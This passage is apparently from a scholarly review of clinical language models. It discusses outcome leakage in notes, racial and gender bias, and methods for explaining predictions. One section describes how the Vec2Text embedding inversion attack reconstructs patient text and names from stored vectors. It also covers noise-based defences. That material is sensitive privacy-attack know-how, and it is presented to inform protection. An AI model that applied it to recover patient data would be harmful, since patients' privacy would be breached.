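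The date of a note matters as well as its wording. Craig and colleagues found that clinicians had written 40% of the discharge notes after the patient left, too late for a risk score based on them to affect the discharge. A note written days later could also mention that the patient had been readmitted.

van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, wanted to make predictions at admission, but few admission notes are publicly available. They rebuilt 48,745 of them from MIMIC-III discharge summaries by keeping only sections whose contents doctors know on arrival, such as the main complaint, earlier illnesses and the physical examination. Some of these sections still contained phrases like "patient deceased", which the team filtered out. No filter can remove hindsight, though. Doctors finish a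 discharge summary when they know how the stay went, and they may leave out suspicions that came to nothing, such as the invented patient's embolism.

Other teams remove the notes or words closest to the outcome. The study of suicide among veterans left out the last six days of notes. Malhotra and colleagues, who predicted an abnormal shock index, masked "shock", "septic" and the names of drugs that support blood pressure, such as dobutamine. The anticoagulants heparin and coumadin, which are also signs of treatment, were still among their model's most influential inputs. This ranking is uncertain because there were only 87 abnormal cases, but it illustrates that masking removes only the signs of treatment that researchers think to list.

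Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used a trained model to help choose which words to mask in clinical notes. The model predicted which of 1,956 spine surgery patients would go home the next day, and 438 did. For those 438, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery, but these contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". They used an attribution method to score how much each word affected the model's predictions, masked the high-scoring words that were also on a list of discharge terms, and trained the model again. In their example sentence, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", they masked only "tomorrow", so the sentence still shows the plan to send the patient home.

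Masking did not consistently change the AUROC, and the retrained model found fewer of the next-day discharges. The team reports better calibration, but the evidence for this is weak. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), by the same team, combined notes with structured data. Its best model's Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) fell from 0.09 to 0.02 after masking. But the published percentages imply that about 23% of patients went home the next day in the test before masking, and only about 4% in the test after it. Predicting a 4% risk for every patient in the second test would score 0.04. Three of the four masked models flagged no patients for next-day discharge.

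The date filter may also have leaked the outcome. The paper describes it as removing longer-staying patients' notes only from the day before discharge onwards. A patient who stayed a week could therefore have a note from the third day after surgery, and any mention of that day would show that he did not go home on the first day.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked phrases reflect legitimate planning. A surgeon's forecast on the day of the operation is available at prediction time and is probably accurate. A bed manager would want the model to use it, but a team studying which patients are medically ready to leave would not.

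### Changing the patient and keeping the note

Notes also reveal patient characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) tested how this affects models' predictions by changing one characteristic in a note and leaving the rest alone. They changed the description and pronouns to alter gender, and added or replaced a word such as "Hispanic" to alter ethnicity. They altered all 9,829 test notes this way and compared the average predictions of three BERT-type models, all fine-tuned on the same rebuilt admission notes.

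| Description in the note | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| No ethnicity | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |

The table shows the average predicted risk of death in hospital. No change moved it by more than 1.6 percentage points, though predictions for individual patients may have shifted more. All three models predicted a lower risk when the note contained the word "transgender" than when it contained "female" or "male". The training data included only seven transgender patients, and the team suspects that the models linked the word to lower risk because these patients were relatively young. That could lead a model to underestimate the risk of an older transgender patient.

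Differences between the models were much larger. PubMedBERT overestimated the risk of death roughly threefold (about 10.5% of patients in the full dataset died), although it had the highest AUROC (0.843, against 0.826 for BioBERT). BioBERT's predictions barely changed with age until the age in the note was over 90, while CORe's followed age closely. The models also predicted a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders for patients aged 73 than for those aged 74, apparently because they treat the two numbers as unrelated words.

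These models are old, but the test works on any model that takes text. It measures sensitivity, and someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether that sensitivity is appropriate. For example, BioBERT gave men a lower probability of urinary tract disorders than women, which is medically reasonable. The test is also limited because it changes only the label, while the rest of the note still describes the original patient.

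### Race without the word

Clinical notes can reveal a patient's race even after explicit mentions of it are removed. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from the nursing notes of nearly 58,000 Black and white patients, about half from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and half from Columbia University's hospital in New York. Models could still predict whether a patient was Black or white, with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each group lowered the Boston AUROC only to 0.73.

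Some clues to race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, high blood pressure and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Others may reflect how nurses observe and write. Bruising, redness and paleness pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses more often miss these signs on darker skin. "Very demanding" appeared in the notes of 0.24% of Black patients and 0.07% of white patients in New York. One model changed its prediction from Black to white when the team added to a note that the mother was "loving and caring".

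Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from notes without race words, and they were right 54% of the time. The test doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that doctors can't detect what the models detect. The team had chosen four notes that a model had classified correctly, four it had got wrong and two it was unsure about, so the model also did little better than chance on these ten notes. The best models also used all of a patient's notes, while the physicians saw one note per patient. Still, the physicians said that about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses, so a doctor who reviews a prediction is unlikely to notice that race influenced it.

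A simulation showed how a model could do harm even when trained on notes without race words. In the simulation, doctors gave a hypothetical treatment to Black patients less often than to equally eligible white patients, and the model was trained on their decisions. The gap in the model's recommendations was about 3 percentage points when the gap in treatment was 10 points, and nearly 10 when the gap in treatment was 30.

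Large language models also carry such associations. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examines two of Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. Only 4.3% of the study's discharge summaries mention race. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

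The researchers then raised this feature by hand and asked whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models' written reasons never mentioned race. Raising a feature by hand is a crude intervention, and the effects were much smaller in realistic tasks where the team only added the patient's race to the text. Switching off the race features barely helped in those tasks, perhaps because the information is too spread out. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that another open model stored patients' gender in a very specific place but their race more diffusely. Telling the Gemma models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of five tests.

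### What a stored vector gives away

Hospitals may protect stored embeddings less carefully than the notes behind them, since a list of numbers looks anonymous. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of vector that a Llama model computes while processing MIMIC-IV discharge notes. They used equal numbers of patients from five recorded racial groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A simple classifier identified the recorded group correctly about 32% of the time from the average of all the token vectors and 23% from the last token's vector. When the team trained the model to hide race in the last token's vector, accuracy fell to 20% for that vector but stayed at 32% for the average. A hospital therefore has to test the exact vector it stores.

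Predictions with 32% accuracy give little information about any one patient. Recovering the text itself is a greater danger. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method called Vec2Text, in which one model guesses the text from its vector. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector, and a second model compares the two vectors and revises the guess. The last two steps then repeat. On 32-token pieces of MIMIC-III notes, with invented names in place of those removed for privacy, Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the pieces word for word.

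Longer texts are harder to recover from their embeddings. On other collections, the overlap between the real and reconstructed words fell from 99% for questions averaging 16 tokens to about 55% for many texts near 128 tokens, the longest tested. So a single vector for a 4,000-token note probably reveals much less of its wording. Systems that search notes by embedding are more vulnerable to reconstruction because they store a vector for each short chunk.

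Vec2Text needs access to the embedding model, but examples in a later paper, *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), show almost complete recovery of the first sentences of MIMIC-III notes without that access. Newer embedding models are not necessarily safer. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters, from a commercial OpenAI model's vectors, compared with 15% for an older open model. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and often followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", so clinical notes may be harder to recover.

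Adding random noise to the vectors hinders such attacks but also damages the vectors. In a MIMIC-III example in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), two existing methods kept 11% of the original similarity in meaning after adding enough noise to hide a patient's age, while the paper's proposed method kept 62%.

Anyone who steals a table of concept codes can read an entry such as "alcohol: past" without any further attack. But the table contains only the columns that somebody chose, so it won't include a daughter's name that a nurse happened to write down. The codes can still identify people. Suppose five conditions each affect 5% of a hospital's 100,000 patients, independently of one another. On average, 0.03 patients would have all five by chance, so someone who knows that a neighbour has them could almost certainly pick out the right row and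 learn everything else in it. Real conditions tend to occur together, which would make the match less certain. A hospital can reduce this risk by deleting columns or merging rare codes into broader ones, but it can't delete the alcohol history from a vector.

### Named variables can mislead too

Named variables do not always prevent these problems, though supporters of extraction sometimes suggest they do. In a well-known example from the 1990s, researchers in the United States used only named variables to train several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 that one of the models, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care,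 and the treatment there made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 8% of patients with asthma die with intensive care, 20% would die without it, and 11% of other patients die. A model that ranks patients with asthma as being at lower risk is correct as long as their care stays the same. If a hospital used the model to send them home, their risk would rise from 8% to 20%.

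The asthma column did not prevent the error, but it let people see it. The researchers rejected a more accurate neural network trained on the same data because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find.

Structured data can leak decisions as well. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of predicting death at the moment a patient comes off a ventilator because the family has decided to end treatment. A column headed "heparin: started" leaks as much as the words in the note do, but a team can see the column and drop it, as the INSIGHT team did with "amyloid".

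Columns can also stand in for race or income. One of the structured models that the NYUTron team used for comparison took the patient's name and insurer as inputs. Several weak proxies can combine into a stronger one. Suppose ten unrelated findings each appear in 30% of one group's records and 20% of another's. Each one alone separates the groups with an AUROC of only 0.55, so a reviewer checking them one at a time might accept all ten. Counting how many of the ten each patient has gives an AUROC of 0.69. A hospital can detect this by training a model to predict race from the columns, as Adam and colleagues did with text, and then ask a clinician about each column that contributes. Sickle cell disease strongly indicates race but is too medically important to leave out, whereas "difficult patient" would be easy to drop.

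Variables filled in by a large language model need an additional check, because the model may use race when it answers. A team's schema might include a question like the one about belligerence in Ahsan and Wallace's experiment, and the answer would then appear in the table as if it were an observed fact. A clinician with the note can at least look for a passage that supports a "yes" answer.

Such checks also depend on interpreting the inputs correctly. In Malhotra and colleagues' shock model, the input "riss" pushed predictions towards "no shock". The team took it to mean risperidone, an antipsychotic drug, but in intensive-care notes it usually stands for "regular insulin sliding scale", a way of adjusting insulin doses to blood sugar.

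## Explaining a prediction made from an embedding

The entries of an embedding have no names, so explaining a readmission risk computed from one means connecting it to words in the note. Several methods do this, and they can disagree about the same prediction. The words a method identifies may also make medical sense but have little to do with how the model computed the risk.

### Deleting words and measuring slopes

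An attribution is a score for each word that is meant to show how much it moved a prediction. Occlusion is the easiest way to get one: delete some words, run the model again and record the change. With made-up risks, the invented note might give these results:

| Text given to the model | Readmission risk |
|---|---|
| Whole note | 30% |
| Without "not managing at home" | 24% |
| Without "Lives alone" | 28% |
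| Without either remark | 17% |
| Without "Denies" | 34% |

Deleting "Not managing at home" lowers the predicted risk by 6 points and deleting "Lives alone" lowers it by 2, but deleting both lowers it by 13. When only one remark is deleted, the other still suggests that the man is struggling, so the separate scores add up to less than the remarks' combined effect.

In the last row, removing "Denies" makes the note record chest pain, so the 4-point rise is the model's response to a symptom the man doesn't have. Occlusion does at least use the model's actual output, like the tests that changed a patient's gender or ethnicity in the note, but it needs one run per word, or about 1,200 runs for an average discharge note at NYU Langone.

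Gradient attribution needs only one extra pass through the network. For each entry of a token's starting vector, the software calculates a slope, which is how fast the predicted risk would change if that entry changed slightly. With 768 entries, each token gets 768 slopes, and the analyst has to choose how to combine them into one score.

The formula used to combine a token's slopes into one score can change the explanation. Suppose a token's vector has only three entries, (1, 1, 2), with slopes of (0.3, −0.4, 0). The length of the slope vector is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, which could make the token look important. The average slope is −0.03, which could make it look irrelevant. Multiplying each slope by its entry and adding the products gives −0.1, which could look like mild evidence against readmission.

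A slope also describes the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen without the word. Suppose a phrase raises the classifier's total from 0 to 6, and with it the risk from 50% to 99.8%. The curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so slope times input is only 0.015, even though the phrase added nearly 50 percentage points. Integrated gradients averages the slopes at many steps between a blank input and the real one, and here it would give the full increase of about 0.50. Another method, LIME, repeatedly hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

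### Attention weights

Attention weights show how much of a word's new vector comes from each word in the text, but not how the new vector affects the prediction. In the earlier example, 67% of the new vector for "PE" came from "neg". Developers are often tempted to display these weights as an explanation because a transformer computes them anyway.

Suppose a classifier's input is a weighted average of two tokens' vectors, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. At full weight, the first vector would add 0.1 to the risk total and the second would add 5. After weighting, they add 0.09 and 0.5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, even though it has only a tenth of the attention.

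A high attention weight on one word can also reflect information from other words. By the last layer, the vector for "home" includes information from "not managing", and perhaps from "Lives alone", so a high weight on "home" could reflect any of these words. The standard BERT model also has 144 sets of attention weights, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and anyone displaying them has to choose some or average them all. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite earlier work in which attention had only weak predictive power. Sved and Lu (2026), in *SHIFAMIND*, a paper on assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, call attention an unreliable proxy for a model's reasoning.

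### Testing explanations against the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, rather than what looks plausible to a reader. One common test masks the words that an explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is faithful, the model's performance should drop faster than it would from masking random words.

To test faithfulness, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked the top-ranked 10% of words, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. They used film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences, with three kinds of neural network. Gradient methods were the most faithful, provided each word's score was the length of its gradient vector. Scores that averaged the entries of that vector agreed with people's choice of important words about as poorly as scores from an untrained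 network, or worse.

The faithful methods were not necessarily the ones that agreed with people. Some clinical studies ask doctors to rate an explanation, as Gehrmann and colleagues did with their network's most influential phrases. These ratings show whether the phrases make medical sense, but a method could earn good ratings by picking out medical words even if the model did not rely on them.

Masking has its own weakness, because a text with 40% of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. Performance may drop simply because the text is unfamiliar. It may also stay high without good reason, and Atanasova and colleagues cite work in which models remained confident after most of their input was removed. For the transformer and the recurrent network, the explanations also scored worst overall on the film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens and were the texts closest in length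 to a clinical note.

Bastings and colleagues avoided the problem by adding made-up words to some training texts so that those words determined the label. A model trained on the mix of altered and unaltered texts got nearly 100% right on test texts containing the added words, while a model trained without them got 50%, which is no better than guessing. The added words must therefore have driven the first model's predictions, and a faithful explanation method should rank them at the top. In some versions a single word determined the label, and in others it took two words, or two words in a particular order.

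The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted, averaged over nine tests on film reviews and Wikipedia comments. It gives results for integrated gradients and LIME at their best settings.

| Method | BERT | Older recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the slope vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, average slope | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
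| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best explanation method for BERT was second worst for the recurrent network. Integrated gradients has stronger theoretical support, but on BERT it did much worse than the length of the gradient. Methods that did well on an easy test also didn't necessarily do well on harder ones. On the recurrent network, gradient times input always found a single planted word, but in film reviews it found only 35% of the planted words when the label depended on two.

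A hospital choosing an attribution method would have to plant words in its own notes and test the method on its own kind of model, rather than rely on the method's reputation. Even then, the test covers only simple word patterns, and a readmission prediction probably rests on many weak hints.

### Word maps from frozen embeddings

The predictions in the study of suicide among US veterans were harder to explain because they came from boosted trees trained on frozen embeddings. A tree's output changes in jumps, for example when entry 212 of the embedding passes 0.110, and the slope between jumps is zero, so gradient methods don't work.

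Levy and colleagues instead used SHAP to find the embedding entries that mattered most to the prediction for a note. SHAP assigns each input its average effect on the prediction over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. They then looked for words whose own vectors differed most from the note's average on those entries, and scored the words by the size of the difference.

This is indirect because a word can stand out on an important entry without having affected the prediction. Suppose the 1,000 words in a note would normally average 0.100 on entry 212. One unusual word has a value of 0.90, which raises the average by 0.0008. Three hundred ordinary words have values of 0.15 and together raise it by 0.015. The average is then 0.1158, above the tree's cut-off of 0.110. The map would highlight the unusual word, but without it the average would still be about 0.115 and the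 prediction would be the same.

Occlusion would work here because it needs only the model's output. The team could have deleted the highlighted words, embedded the note again and checked whether the predicted risk changed, but the main results include no such test.

The published word lists vary in clinical relevance. For Clinical Longformer, the top five words were "harm", "minute", "done", "thought" and "suicide". For BioClinicalBERT, they were "blood", "shift", "minute", "assessment" and "assistance", with "suicide" in 33rd place. For Clinical BigBird, which most often predicted best, the top three were "call", "name" and "note", and "suicide" is not among the 40 words listed. Levy and colleagues describe the top terms as consistently reflecting clinically salient themes, which fits the Longformer list much better than the other two.

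The maps of individual notes need even more caution because they explain predictions made from rewritten text rather than the clinicians' original notes. To protect privacy, the team had a language model rewrite the notes while keeping some of the high-scoring words, ran the prediction again on the new text, and displayed only parts of it.

Word counts predicted about as well in this study and do not require this extra step, because a decision tree can split directly on how often "suicide" appears.

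### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to translate the embedding itself into something people can name. A network can store more concepts than it has entries by letting them overlap, which is one reason single entries mean so little. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. In the form that most recent clinical work uses, it computes

z = TopK(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

h is the original vector, and z is a much longer list of numbers called features. The matrix Wₑ and the constants bₑ turn h into a score for each feature, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_d and b_d then rebuild an approximation of h, called ĥ, from the few features that remain. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared difference between h and ĥ. Because only a few features can be active at once, each one tends to represent a pattern that recurs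 across many inputs.

Ideally, the invented note would have a few active features, corresponding to heart failure, a blood thinner and trouble at home. If the trouble-at-home feature had a value of 1.6 and a risk model gave it a weight of 0.5, a doctor could see that it added 0.8 to the total. Somebody has to name the features first, usually by examining the texts that activate them most. A name may be too narrow, as it would have been for the race feature that Ahsan and Wallace found using discharge summaries.

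Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, tested how stable and useful such features are. The model they studied processes sequences of coded events, such as a high troponin result (a sign of heart damage) or a dose of an antibiotic, rather than notes. They turned its vectors of 384 numbers into 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time.

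Some features made clinical sense, such as the strongest single predictor of death, which responded to high troponin together with a high white cell count. But when the team trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features appeared in all three runs. A hospital that explained a patient's risk with one of these features might find no matching feature after retraining the autoencoder, even if the underlying model and the patient's record had not changed.

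The features also reduce accuracy. The table gives AUROCs for predicting death using only events from an early window, which excludes late clues such as orders for comfort care.

| Data | Counts of events | Original vectors | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 208 hospitals, first 48 hours | 0.827 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.864 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| Outpatients, first year | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.697 |

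The loss is small in the first row. In the other two rows, the sparse features did worse than counting events, although the outpatient figures are based on only 41 deaths. With the complete records, the sparse features did better than the original vectors on all three datasets, but this is weak evidence in their favor because those records include the end of the stay, when the events themselves show who is dying.

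The team also tried to show that the features do what their names suggest. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and it did so in the model's simulated patients. Switching off the features for high INR should have weakened this effect. In three of four experiments, it changed the effect more than switching off random features did on average, but in every experiment some random sets changed it at least as much.

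*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to clinical notes by applying sparse autoencoders separately to embeddings of abdominal CT scans, laboratory values and the free-text findings sections of radiology reports. It did not include other clinical notes. A language model named each feature after comparing 20 patients who strongly activated it with 20 who didn't. The model then had to use the name to sort a shuffled set of new patients, which is a sensible check that the name describes the feature and not just the examples.

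Of 4,285 features, 397 were significantly associated with at least one future disease. A report feature named for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and enlarged veins predicted liver cancer one to four years later. Each standard-deviation increase in the feature was associated with 2.45 times the odds of liver cancer in the Stanford patients used for discovery and 1.64 times the odds at the Mayo Clinic.

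Naming the features made it possible to check whether other conditions explained a feature's links to outcomes, which a raw embedding does not allow. The feature for fluid in the abdomen was linked to 68 outcomes, but 54 of those links disappeared after the team adjusted for related findings and basic patient characteristics, probably because the fluid is often a sign of another serious illness.

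However, nobody could properly name the feature linked to the most outcomes (96 of 141). It came from the scans, relates to the liver and bile ducts, and correlates with past removal of the gallbladder. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised disease pattern. It may also be a mixture, since they acknowledge that some features needed several distinct findings to describe them. They froze the autoencoders before applying them at other hospitals, so each feature was calculated the same way everywhere, but this does not show whether a second training run would find the same features.

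*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) uses sparse features to explain search results. The texts were medical questions and passages from journals and websites, not clinical notes, but hospital systems that search notes by embedding work the same way. The similarity score that ranks the passages is a sum with one term per feature, so the arithmetic of the explanation is exact, though the feature names are approximate.

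In one example, a user asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer 23rd. A developer could find the reason in the feature scores and act on it. The acne passage scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", which together outweighed its score of zero on "infant health".

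Training on medical questions with known answers improved search on similar material. With 64 active features, one embedding model's ranking score (out of 100) rose from 53.1 to 57.1, but it fell from 77.2 to 68.8 on a different collection of medical literature. The feature descriptions were also less accurate on other collections. When a language model used them to predict whether a feature would be active on a text, the correlation with its actual activity was 0.44 on the original collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 on the others. Five medical experts did much better, with 27 of 30 correct when the team averaged their answers, but the team had drawn the 30 features from the 60 that scored best for interpretability.

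### Models that compare patients

The methods so far explain models that were built without explanation in mind. Other researchers design the model so that the grounds for a prediction are part of the calculation. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPatient, a model that uses earlier patients as these grounds. It uses admission notes, which the same researchers had rebuilt from MIMIC-III, to predict which of 1,266 diagnosis groups a patient will have at discharge.

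For each diagnosis, ProtoPatient learns an attention vector that picks out relevant tokens, and a prototype, a point in the embedding space that represents a typical case. It averages the note's token vectors using the attention weights and measures the distance d from the result to the prototype. The prediction is 1/(1 + eᵈ), so a shorter distance gives a higher score. No score can exceed 0.5, so the scores are better for ranking than as probabilities. The doctor sees the highlighted words and the training patient closest to the prototype. In the paper's example, a pedestrian hit by a bicycle who lost consciousness is matched with an earlier patient "struck by vehicle" who had a similar coma score.

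ProtoPatient did this without losing accuracy. Its AUROC, averaged over the diagnoses, was 0.869, compared with 0.835 for PubMedBERT, the model it was built on, and the largest gains were for rare diagnoses. Its attention weights are also a better guide to what influenced the prediction than those in an ordinary transformer, because they are applied immediately before the prediction. But each token's vector still contains information from neighbouring tokens, so a word may be highlighted because of the words around it.

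The team ran a masking test on three diagnoses: sepsis, pneumonia and bleeding in the brain. Performance fell faster when they masked ProtoPatient's highlighted words than when they masked the words chosen by LIME, occlusion or two gradient methods. But they applied those four methods to PubMedBERT rather than to ProtoPatient. The steeper fall could mean that ProtoPatient's highlights are more faithful, or only that ProtoPatient is more sensitive to missing words.

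Two doctors also examined the output for 20 patients. For 21 of the 23 main diagnoses, the earlier patient showed typical signs of the disease, and in 17 cases the doctors found the comparison helpful. They judged the highlights mostly relevant for 78 of the 88 diagnoses that the model predicted correctly (89%) and for 70% of the 71 that it predicted wrongly. Some of these 71 may have been real conditions missing from the codes, but a doctor still can't rely on irrelevant highlights to spot a wrong prediction.

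The model has one prototype per diagnosis, so it also shows the same earlier patient for everyone with a given diagnosis. Van Aken and colleagues acknowledge that most diseases present in several ways. For an older woman whose heart attack began with nausea, the model might show a man with crushing chest pain.

### ShifaMind

Sved and Lu's system, ShifaMind, predicts which of 50 common diagnosis codes apply to a MIMIC-IV discharge summary. It is meant to route each decision through 160 named clinical concepts, such as "fever", "insulin" and "ejection". It resembles a concept bottleneck model, which predicts from one score per concept, but ShifaMind passes far more information than that to its final prediction step.

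Each concept has a learned query that uses attention to collect information from the note's tokens into a vector of 768 numbers. ShifaMind averages the 160 vectors into one, p, and multiplies each entry of p by a number between 0 and 1 from a "gate", g:

z = g ⊙ p

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After a rescaling step, the diagnosis codes depend on z alone. The gate's values depend on p and on a summary vector of the whole note.

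A clinician doesn't see z, though, only concept scores. A separate part of the model computes these from the whole-note summary, having learned to match labels produced by NegEx-style rules. The diagnosis calculation never uses the scores, so if a clinician saw "insulin: 0.9" for a patient who had never taken insulin and corrected it to 0, the predicted diagnoses would not change, unlike in the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues.

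ShifaMind's F1, averaged over the 50 codes, was 0.712, about the same as the best conventional system's 0.711. A standard bottleneck using the same language model and 160 concepts scored only 0.164. But a version of ShifaMind that replaced the concept vector p with the ordinary note summary still scored 0.689, so the concepts added only 0.023.

Sved and Lu also report that ShifaMind beat the standard bottleneck on three measures of interpretability. Two count how many true diagnoses the model finds when related concepts are present, so a model that finds few diagnoses will score badly on them even if its reasoning is clear. The third compares slopes with respect to two kinds of input, and its scale depends on the model.

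Their recent masking test on clinical text is more informative. They took 917 correct predictions whose notes mentioned the concepts most closely related to the diagnosis, and masked those mentions. The probability of the predicted diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the patient's other diagnoses fell by 0.020, so the model responds to the relevant words. But the predicted diagnosis fell more than the others in only 69% of cases. Every prediction also started above 0.5, so an average fall of 0.134 leaves most of the probability in place. Other words in the note must supply much of the evidence.

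The test also acts on words in the note, not on the concept queries inside the model. Sved and Lu write that the test doesn't establish that each query still corresponds to the concept it started from, and they don't present the queries as validated detectors of named concepts.

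## What clinicians can check, and whether they need to

A clinician who doubts a prediction about the invented patient has the note, the system's output and perhaps two minutes to check it. Whether they can find a mistake depends on the kind of mistake and on what the system displays. The table below assumes that a pipeline or a large language model fills in the variables, that a short formula calculates readmission risk from them, and that every entry links to the passage it came from. The last column describes models such as NYUTron, from Jiang and colleagues.

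| Error | Example | Extraction pipeline | Variables filled in by a large language model | Embedding or end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Ejection fraction: 45% | Noticeable, because the linked passage gives 20% | Noticeable in the same way | Hidden, because the model displays no values |
| Wrong assertion status | Chest pain: present | Noticeable if the link shows "Denies" as well as "chest pain" | Noticeable if the quoted passage includes "Denies" | Hidden |
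| Omission | No entry for trouble at home | Noticeable only by reading the note | The same, though "not documented" suggests where to look | Hidden |
| Invented fact | Diabetes: present | Rare, because each entry starts from words in the note | Noticeable, because no passage supports the entry | Hidden |
| Wrong weight in the final model | Heart failure lowers the risk | Noticeable in a short formula | Noticeable in a short formula | Noticeable only by testing many altered notes |
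| Missing context | His daughter moves in tomorrow, but nobody wrote it down | Noticeable to anyone who knows the family, and the formula shows which entries it affects | The same | Noticeable to anyone who knows the family, but not how far it affects the risk |

An end-to-end model may well treat "Denies chest pain" as chest pain, but the error would be hidden because the model has no entry for chest pain that anyone could compare with the note. Occlusion could show whether "Denies" affects the predicted risk, but not whether the model handles it correctly.

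Once the daughter has arrived, a clinician who can see the formula knows which part of the risk estimate is out of date. In the made-up formula used earlier, living alone and not coping at home together add 1.0 to the patient's total, and without them his estimated risk would be 18% instead of 38%. The 18% isn't a forecast of what her help will achieve.

Phenotyping is easier to check than prediction, whatever the method. If a model flags a patient as having heart failure, a clinician can open the note and look for "CHF", even if nobody can follow the model's calculation. Missed patients are harder to find, because nobody has a reason to open the note of a patient the software didn't flag.

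### Links to the source sentence

A link records where in the note an entry came from, usually as the positions of the first and last characters. Pipelines need little extra work to do this, since a dictionary match or a tagged phrase already has a position. A large language model has to output a quotation of the passage, which may contain errors. Software can reject any entry whose quotation isn't in the note.

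That search doesn't detect when a real quotation fails to support the answer. Suppose the model records "pulmonary embolism: present" and quotes "?PE, started heparin". The quotation is in the note, but the next two words are "CT neg", and a hurried reviewer who sees only the quotation may accept it as proof. A link should therefore open the note at the quoted passage instead of showing the quotation alone.

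Links can't reveal omissions, because a missing entry has no link. When three doctors compared the MIMIC-Note-Extract tables with the original discharge summaries, they recorded 444 mistakes, of which 231 were missing items. A reviewer who checked every link without error would have found at most the other 213, or 48%.

A fixed list of questions helps somewhat, because an omission appears as "not documented" and a nurse who knows the man can't cope may query it. Software could also highlight any text that isn't linked to an entry. In the invented note, if the pipeline had no rule for social circumstances, only "Lives alone, not managing at home" would be highlighted. In a real note, most of the highlighted text would be templates and copied passages, so highlighting would work better after a tool like TRACE had removed them.

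Links to the source passages should save reviewers time. The physician in the CLEAR study needed 57 seconds per variable per note without help. If opening a link and judging the passage took 10 seconds, checking six variables in a note would take one minute instead of nearly six. A reviewer who also read the whole note for missing facts would save much less time.

### When a name promises too much

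An entry can match its source sentence and still mislead, because a column's name may not describe what the column measures. In the cancer study from Essen, where extracted variables predicted survival best, Kiermeyer and colleagues checked their variables in several ways.

Most of the diseases other than cancer that Llama 4 Scout reported were missing from the hospital's diagnosis codes, so the team checked the patient records by hand for a random sample of these cases from each group of diseases. The model was right in 266 of 269 cases among the lung cancer patients and 242 of 251 among the colon cancer patients, which is good evidence that it seldom makes false reports of a disease. The review doesn't show how many diseases the model missed, because it covered only those the model had reported. Testing for omissions would take a random sample of patients for whom the model reported nothing.

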